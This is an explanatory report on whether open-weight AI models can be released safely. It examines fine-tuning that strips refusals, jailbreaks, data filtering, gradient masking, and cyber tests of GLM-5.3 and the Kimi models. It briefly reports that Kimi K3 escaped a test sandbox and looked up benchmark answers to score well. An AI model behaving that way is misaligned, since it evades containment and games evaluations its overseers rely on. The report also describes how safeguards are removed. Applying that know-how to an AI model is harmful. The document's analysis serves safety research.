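# Can frontier-level AI models be distributed cheaply and safely? Technical safeguards and the evidence needed to trust them

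## What is handed over with a model's weights, and what would count as safe?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own or rented computers, and change it. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and users send it requests through a website or programming interface. Some models of both kinds now have dangerous capabilities, which could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards against misuse of these capabilities and keep adjusting those safeguards. Researchers are still trying to find out whether any technical method can provide the same protection for an open-weight model.

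The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, trained its model GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In August 2026, only selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-September the weights were public, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in) without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic published the study and sells Claude as a closed model, so it has a stake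 in that comparison, but the government's finding is consistent with the study's account of GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, wrote in November that open-weight models had not yet reached the capability level at which removing abilities from the weights becomes critical. Both work at Reflection, an AI company. Their paper starts from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so their judgement and the view that models have already reached that level may partly concern different dangers.

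There are still good reasons to publish weights. A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model without sending data to the developer, and can rely on it not to change unexpectedly. Outside researchers can study its internals, which some safety work requires. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its own models, adds that without strong open models, the expertise to train and run AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories. A safeguard that ruined the model for these users would defeat the purpose of releasing it.

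### Where the weights come from

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake a little less likely. Through this process, knowledge builds up across the weights as a whole, which is one reason engineers cannot simply look up a dangerous fact and delete it.

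In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during this stage.

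The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the pretrained network further on a much smaller set of examples. It can adapt a general model to a specific task, such as reading X-ray images, and it costs far less than pretraining. The same report mentions a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned for about $10,000, though the cost of pretraining that model was not public. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, for good purposes or bad.

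In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model by rewarding it for declining harmful requests and penalising it for complying, until it declines reliably. This changes how the model responds when somebody asks how to make a weapon, but it changes little of what the model learned in pretraining, so the ability to answer stays in the parameters.

### What copying and running cost

Making a frontier-level model, one about as capable as the strongest in use, is very expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing because the trained model is a file. The cost of running a copy falls in between, and the main constraint is memory.

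A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 12 trillion bits, or about 1.5 terabytes. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the full weights of a similar model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, under a licence that lets people download, modify and fine-tune it (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). At exactly 4 bits per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud provider Hyperstack, partly because the number format stores an extra scaling value for every block of parameters. Downloading it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours.

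An ordinary computer can store such a file but cannot run the model at a useful speed, because the chips must hold the weights in their own fast memory, with room left for the text being processed. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough, with 288 gigabytes each, or about 2.3 terabytes in total. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a recipe for running the model with the widely used vLLM software, spreads it over two linked servers when the chips are older H200s. Few individuals own machines like these, but cloud companies rent them out, and a renter needs them only while the job runs.

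The price of a single job can be low. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a simulated attack on a corporate network in which a model may process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words). At the developers' advertised prices, one run cost roughly $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ, and a person who rented a whole cluster for a single run would pay far more. Even so, the need for hardware mostly deters casual users. It would hardly hinder a well-funded criminal group, and smaller models need less hardware.

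### Why the usual safeguards stay behind

Much of what protects a closed model is outside the model itself. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that OpenAI built around models such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. The filters block inputs or outputs that look harmful. The company can also check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse, and ban accounts.

All of this depends on requests passing through the company's servers. A person who downloads the weights decides what other software to run with them. Developers can publish a filter with the weights, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider this very valuable, presumably because honest operators will leave it on. But a dishonest operator can switch it off with no effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety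 Research Priorities* (2026) reaches the same judgement on external filters. The same model can therefore have good safeguards on one host and none on another. Z.ai, for example, can police its own hosted service, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, but it cannot control how the same weights are used on someone else's machine.

Refusal training, by contrast, is passed on with the weights, but anyone who has them can train the refusals away, and AISI describes this as often easy. Casper and colleagues note that harmless customisation can also weaken refusals, so a business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may loosen its safeguards without meaning to. When Thinking Machines assessed its Inkling models for release, it could not treat refusals as a durable safeguard, so it fine-tuned versions of the models to comply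 with harmful requests and tested what those versions could do. The company based its decision on those results, its other internal evaluations and tests by four outside organisations.

Altered copies of open-weight models are easy to find on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share such models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Many remained in November. The site's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking, but others with similar descriptions stayed up.

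The 6,500 figure shows that removing safeguards has become routine and that people who do it often give the result away, so later users don't have to repeat the work. It is not a count of dangerous models, because a tag is only a claim about a model and doesn't show how capable the model was to begin with. Many people also want an unrestricted model for ordinary reasons, and the developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said that a determined criminal could remove the safeguards alone, but that free distribution makes the result available to everyone.

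Finally, a developer cannot take back a release of model weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published the same year. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working and people could go on sharing them. Closed models also have many weaknesses, but their developers can repair them after release. For example, xAI and Google can still work on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The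 developer of an open-weight model has to make its safeguards work before release, including against methods of attack that may not exist yet.

### A condition for a safe release

What would "getting it right" mean? Proud and Fram put it in a form that tests can check. After any attack within a budget *B*, and under any way of asking, the model's dangerous performance must stay at or below a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau), while its useful abilities lose no more than ε (epsilon). In slightly simplified notation:

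ΔU(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε

max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, taken over every attack *a* in A(B) and every question format *f* in F

The symbol θ₀ (theta) stands for the original weights, and θ for the weights after the developer has applied a safeguard. ΔU is the useful ability lost between the two. The first line is needed because a developer could satisfy the second perfectly by publishing random numbers. In their experiments, Proud and Fram used harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. One was the programming language Perl, which they tried to remove while keeping Python and Bash. There, ε meant that any fall in the share of problems the model solved had to be less than ten percentage points for each of Python and Bash.

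In the second line, *a* is an attack and a(θ) is the model it produces. The attacks that matter most for open weights are forms of tampering, either further training or direct changes to the weights. A(B) is the set of all attacks possible within a budget *B*, measured in dollars, computing time or training examples. The circumvention cost is the smallest budget at which the second line fails, meaning that an attacker can recover a useful amount of the dangerous capability. Since altered copies circulate freely, *B* should match the resources of the best-equipped person who might do the work and publish the result, rather than those of the typical misuser.

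F is the set of ways to ask, and M_f is the model's score on the dangerous task when the tester asks in format *f*. The format matters because a model can fail one kind of question and pass another. Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 that they were asked directly. In a different format, the models picked the true answer 90.8% of the time when it was among the options, compared with 96.2% for the unmodified model. The comparison has a weakness, because across all 159 facts the models did no better than the smaller model that supplied the options. It still shows that a refusal or a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has lost the knowledge.

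The word "cast" refers to rounding. Developers usually train with more digits per weight than they publish, and rounding can wipe out small changes, including the ones a safeguard made. The condition therefore applies to the weights in the form people will run.

Choosing τ requires a judgement about harm, and the threshold should be stricter when a model is cheap to run, because an attacker can try repeatedly. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The true figure would probably be lower, because real attempts are not independent and the model may fail on some flaws every time. A threshold for success on a single attempt still means little without some idea of how many attempts an attacker can afford.

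The hardest part of the condition is the "max", which means the worst result over every affordable attack and every format. One successful attack proves that a safeguard fails, but failed attacks can't quite prove that it holds, because testers try only some of the possibilities. Proud and Fram caution that where they failed to restore an ability, they had tried only a finite set of attacks and question formats. They also worked with public models of at most 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of Kimi K3.

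No safeguard can satisfy the condition for every *B*. If the budget is large enough to train a new model from scratch, the attacks in A(B) include ignoring the published weights and building another model that has the dangerous capability, and nothing about θ can prevent that. Casper and colleagues describe a similar limit, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Training from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than nearly everyone who might want to misuse a model can afford, so a safeguard that raised the circumvention cost close to that figure would be very valuable. However, the protection it adds is limited by the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative, which for some attackers may be another model that is already public.

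## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of training?

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, whereas refusal training comes later and leaves the knowledge in the weights. Anyone who wants a filtered model to have the dangerous capability has to teach it using their own documents.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest public tests of leaving dangerous knowledge out of training. The team, mostly from AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several language models from scratch, each with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a filtered version.

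### How a filter works

The developer first has to define which knowledge to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. A companion collection of 24,453 documents covers the same topics. Because they used a proxy for the dangerous knowledge, they could publish their methods and models without revealing how to make a weapon.

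The next step was a keyword screen that took little compute. A language model read the companion documents and listed their key terms, about 6,000 in all according to EleutherAI's summary of the study, *Deep Ignorance*. A simple program then searched more than 400 million documents for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went into the training data without further screening.

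The screen flags a lot of harmless text, because a word like "pathogen" also appears in leaflets on kitchen hygiene. The third step therefore passes the flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely each is to be about the forbidden subject. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Because the classifier processes only flagged documents, it used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train the main model.

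The developer then trains a model from scratch on what is left. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so that no filtered model would do worse just because it had less data. The final phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, included extra instructional and specialised text. Their strong filter removed every document the screen had flagged, without using the classifier. This took out 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. It replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on plenty of ordinary science.

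Finally, the developer tests both what the model should have lost and what it should have kept. Lost knowledge is hard to test for because a model can often pick the right answer without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, a program that always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore made two stricter versions. One has 868 questions and leaves out any that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions. The model is never shown the options together, and the tester checks which answer it assigns the highest probability.

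On the second version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the first, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models that had undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles how a finished model processes dangerous topics. The filtered models showed no loss outside biology in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The unfiltered model had modest ability, since the team had trained it only until it got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right.

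### What further training brings back

Tampering is the more important test for open weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology text like the text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout. Earlier defences, which developers apply to a finished model, tend to fail within a few hundred steps.

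Filtering also remained effective after harmless customisation. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the excluded biology, whereas it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

One form of tampering, interfering directly with the models' internal activity, did better and raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. It did not do the same for scores in the stricter format, and the team suspects the models had picked up tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

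O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, because a person who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training documents to be scarcer, since an attacker has to collect or write them, which would take expertise for real weapons work. They also point out that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

The team also tried teaching models false biology. They had another model rewrite the companion documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the final training phase. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They guess that even incorrect biology text taught the models enough vocabulary to exploit weaknesses in the test.

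Filtering seems to work better for some dangers than others. Removing toxic text has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because insulting someone takes no precise knowledge. A model can get facts about a virus, by contrast, only from a small number of documents. Casper and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and reached a similar view, that filters have worked for whole scientific fields but not for niche topics within them. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

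### What filters get wrong

A filter can miss a dangerous document or throw out a harmless one. Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) puts the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 98% recall and 44% precision. At those rates, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless, and it would miss about 20,000 of every million dangerous ones.

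Anthropic's study of its own filters shows how hard it is to predict whether a filter will work. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built six kinds of classifier to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best was a large model given written instructions, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used a small fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. When they filtered with the two in sequence, the model trained on the remaining data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because they had graded the classifiers on AI-written documents, which differ from real web pages.

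With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's lead over chance shrank by a third. At that setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any test of ordinary ability. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt chemistry and biology. The drop on dangerous questions was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the models, filters and question formats all differed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what their filter had removed.

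Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI also filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Casper and colleagues cite a later study that found the filter ineffective. The reason is hard to determine because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how. Stella Biderman, a member of the *Deep Ignorance* team, told Fortune that the big companies "are incredibly secretive" about such work.

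Part of the difficulty is that filtering whole documents is imprecise. An article about a hydroponic farm may contain a single sentence on disease, and the filter has to keep or discard the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the most effective version of the method replaced each one with a blank placeholder.

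They measured the effect of filtering by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, it needed about a thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and misused medical words in open answers, as in "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

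A filtered model may still need to refuse dangerous questions. Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens helped models learn to do this, though one might expect it to make such questions harder to recognise. When they trained models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on text with placeholders for the filtered tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed struggled to distinguish medical questions from ordinary requests.

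Token filtering is also sensitive to labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing far more text than seems necessary, because a large enough model can learn most ordinary subjects from what remains, although it will perform somewhat worse across subjects.

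### Confining a subject to removable parts

Because some dangerous text will get through, another group of methods tries to control where the model stores what it learns from that text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced the approach. The gradient is the set of changes that the training algorithm works out for the weights after each batch of text. Gradient routing sends the changes from dangerous text to one part of the network, which the developer deletes when training ends.

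Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the forbidden subject. Training on text labelled dangerous changes only the reserved part. For text labelled safe, they switch off the reserved part, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

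The advantage appears when some dangerous text is unlabelled, because the reserved part, once it has begun to specialise, also absorbs most of what the model learns from that text. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which means less than 1% had leaked into the rest of the network. With a filter, all 144 million tokens would have gone into training as if they were safe.

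They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Here the labels came from a real classifier, and many articles on medicine or chemistry also contained some biology. Masking made better use of these imperfect labels than filtering did. The masked model learned less biology than a model whose filter had also removed all the neighbouring sciences, and it kept more of those sciences. However, it learned everything else only as well as a model trained with 5% to 6% less computing power. Masking was also no harder to undo than the strictest filter, since in both cases the model caught up with an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology.

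Filtering still works best when the labels are complete. In the original *Gradient Routing* experiments, which used models with 28 million parameters, the model trained on perfectly filtered data was the hardest to retrain on the removed material.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, gives each subject its own small module. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. When they deleted any module, the model performed much like one trained without data on that module's subject.

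In another test, half the training data had no labels. With its modules deleted, the GRAM model did as well on the missing subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Even the 60% figure overstates how much knowledge remained, because part of the score reflects general skill with language, which a model can learn from any text.

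GRAM could also make safe distribution cheaper. A developer could train one model, delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights, and keep the full model on its own servers for vetted scientists. With filtering, each version needs its own training run, so the five versions in this experiment would have cost five times as much to train. Roland and colleagues do not yet know whether the separation remains after the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

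### Do the results carry over to large models?

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The best evidence on whether filtering would work at that size comes from trends across smaller models, which are encouraging so far. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with every increase in scale. Roland and colleagues found the same for both filtering and GRAM between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

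They offer a plausible reason. A small model spends most of its training learning how language works in general, which it can learn from harmless text. A larger model goes on to learn the facts of each subject, which requires documents about that subject. Leaving a subject out should therefore create a bigger gap in a larger model's knowledge.

But this gap is measured against an unfiltered model of the same size, while the threshold τ for a safe release is a fixed level of dangerous performance. Suppose the slowdown stayed at 7,000-fold in larger models and applied to biology as well as medicine. A filtered model trained with 7,000 times the computing power of the *Deep Ignorance* models would then do about as well on the forbidden subject as their unfiltered model, which got half the WMDP-Bio questions right. The slowdown has to keep growing as models get larger for the danger to stay low,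 and nobody has published a test of whether it does in a frontier-level model.

It is less clear whether larger filtered models resist tampering better. Roland and colleagues found that they resisted fine-tuning better, but every model was attacked with the same half a million tokens, which is a proportionally smaller dose for a larger model. Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning it took to fully recover the filtered knowledge, and found that this amount fell as a share of the original training as models grew. It fell faster for models that had gone through unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training, so filtering remained the more resistant method.

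Larger models may also learn more from the documents that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious text in training data, showing that the number of documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. If dangerous knowledge works the same way, a filter that works for a small model could let too much through for a large one. Rathi and Radford accept that their trend might reverse at some size for this reason. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, leakage through masking shrank as models grew, but the largest model had 64 million parameters.

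### Working out or looking up what is missing

A strong model might also reconstruct a missing subject from what it knows. Thinking Machines considers this possible but sees reason for hope in biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific findings about protocols, conditions and reagents. Someone had to discover these by experiment, and a model usually learns them from particular documents.

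There is evidence that models can combine scattered hints. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which no single training example gave enough information to identify a concept, but the models inferred it from the examples together and used it in new tasks. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Imran, Lamb and Atkinson trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, without including any of their conversations. When later given typical replies, the model could name at least one of the chatbots they came from.

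Naming a chatbot is far easier than reconstructing a laboratory method, so these experiments show only that the mechanism exists. The filtering studies cannot show how much a more capable model could reconstruct, because their models were too weak to reason through a long technical problem. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning models trained on biological sequences, rather than ordinary text, quickly recovered some of the knowledge that developers had excluded. Those models may have learned the underlying patterns from related sequences.

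Giving the model the missing information is simpler, and this is the main weakness O'Brien and colleagues found in filtering. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they could read the facts they had never learned. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

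Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how a model handles the subject even when the answer is in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted these questions, and they also held up better against prompts full of worked examples and direct interference with their internal activity. But combining fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence, including the combined ones. This is a serious gap for an open-weight model, since the same person can do both.

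O'Brien and colleagues argue that the danger is limited, because a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model. That argument is persuasive for a single fact but weaker for a long project, where a capable model could read hundreds of papers, identify the ones that matter and combine them. However, the team chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand, so good scores are weak evidence that a filtered model could do expert work from documents. Such a model might use documents poorly if it makes basic errors, such as mistaking a cyst for a bacterium.

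Rathi and Radford add that a model working from documents would have to reason at length about the dangerous subject, which gives a monitoring system more chances to detect it. That protects a closed model, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave the monitoring out.

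## Can hacking skill be left out in the same way?

In July 2026, Thinking Machines hypothesized that developers may be able to separate some dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. The hope that developers can withhold biology's specific findings from a model is part of this broader hypothesis. It contradicts the common assumption that a model that improves in general will also get better at dangerous things, even if no one trains it on them. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could publish a model that is strong in general but weak in a few chosen areas.

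The company hopes to leave out only capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge. It also warns that dangerous technical skills may be too hard to separate from ordinary ones, and this is probably hardest for hacking.

### Why hacking is harder to separate

Most exploits start from a bug. To find one, a person or a model reads code, works out what the program does in unusual cases, runs it, sees what goes wrong and tries again. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs. Attackers have some knowledge of their own, such as how to turn a crash into control of a machine, but much of it concerns how memory and operating systems work, which people who write operating systems also need to know.

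A model can also learn hacking by practice. A computer can check in moments whether an exploit works, so a model can improve by trial and error without reading anything about security. It can't discover the conditions for a biological experiment this way, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. Learning hacking by practice weakens one of the main arguments for filtering, that an attacker would struggle to collect good training documents, because a set of vulnerable programs to practise on could replace those documents.

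Defenders need hacking skill too. Thinking Machines notes that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. A model that knew nothing about vulnerabilities would have been a poor starting point for that work.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers some evidence on each side. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Nobody had asked it to carry out a cyberattack, and breaking out was a means of scoring well on the test.

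However, K3 was much worse at writing exploits than the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American government institutes ran together in July. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It gives credit for each stage of an exploit, up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 never reached that final stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

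The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, may explain the gap. Closed models usually block requests for exploits, so training data drawn from their answers would contain few of them. If so, K3 became a strong general model without learning the most dangerous part of hacking, as the separability hypothesis predicts. However, this explanation is a guess, and K3 may just be weaker at all hard technical problems.

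### What Moonshot removed

In October 2026 Moonshot published a more direct test. According to its launch post on the Kimi website, Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The tasks came from hundreds of fields.

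During this work, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security material in the data for mid-training, a stage in which developers continue training on a more selective mix of text and code. For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

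It then compared the published version with one that had kept the security data, using its own test of exploit development. The tasks used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. For each flaw, each model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run arbitrary code with the software's usual protections switched on.

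The version that kept the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81.0%. Constantin adds that the original K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. All four figures come from Moonshot.

Maier calls this a rare with-and-without comparison. The design is good because both versions started from the same model, and the security data was the difference Moonshot set out to test. A gap in scores between two different companies' models would have many possible explanations.

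### How much difference it made

Extra training raised the score by 57 percentage points in the version with the security data and by 48 points in the version without it. Removing the data therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement. The published model is still far better at writing exploits than K3.

Even that sixth is uncertain. All four scores are consistent with a test of just 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 19, 17, 7 and 18. The test could also have had 42 tasks, or many more. But if it had 21, the whole effect of the removal was two tasks, which could easily be luck.

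Allowing three attempts per task makes the two versions look more alike than they are. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a score of 90.5% within three attempts would mean about 54% on a single attempt, and 81.0% would mean about 43%. Someone using the published version would then need roughly 28% more attempts for each success, a real but small disadvantage.

Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks may be considerably easier, or the hints may help a lot. The results therefore don't show that K3.1 Pro can exploit 81% of recent flaws.

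Removing the security data doesn't seem to have made the model useless for programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding tasks, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But measuring how much the removal reduced coding ability would require scores for both versions, since the version trained with the security data might have scored even higher.

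### Where the remaining skill came from

The version that kept its security data practiced security tasks during reinforcement learning, which is training in security whatever the purpose. Maier's claim that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, and that the ability came along with broad coding data, is therefore too strong for that version. The published version is a better example, because it improved by 48 points after Moonshot had tried to remove all security material.

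The simplest explanation is that general coding practice carries over to hacking. A model that has learned to read a large body of code, test its guesses and keep going after failures can use the same habits to write an exploit. Moonshot's test favours this kind of skill because the model starts with the source code and a hint, so it doesn't have to find the flaw unaided. Removal might make more difference on tasks that give less help.

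But some of the skill may have come from security material. Moonshot's filter could have missed some of it, as every filter does, and a general coding task can involve a security flaw without being labelled as a security task. K3 had also finished its original pretraining before any of this began, and Moonshot did not redo it. If that pretraining included a lot of material about exploits, the later coding practice may have taught K3 to apply it.

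If the skill came from ordinary programming, no filter could remove it without also damaging the model's coding. If it came from documents the filter missed or from pretraining, a better or earlier filter might work. Moonshot's experiment can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that removing security data from the later stages of training did not prevent a large increase in hacking ability.

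### How the published model did in outside tests

In December AISI tested whether K3.1 Pro could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. The tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build with a chain of attack steps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new ranges K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic introduced in June. No earlier open-weight model had reached that level.

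*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the first range, a small company network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model broke into the hardest range, Zero Energy, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so shortly before.

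The networks had some real protection. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) explains that every machine in Doing Life ran antivirus software and that the designers had switched off the weaker login methods. The attack started inside the network and took 23 steps. K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average, and Mythos 5 reached step 19. In the harder version, the models started outside the network without passwords and could reach only a website that the designers had deliberately left vulnerable.

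Ten attempts per range, or twelve on Zero Energy, were too few to detect a modest difference between the two models. The tests also had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack, and both versions of Doing Life contained a planted route to the goal, though Zero Energy did not. Faisal reports the institute's judgement that neither model can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses.

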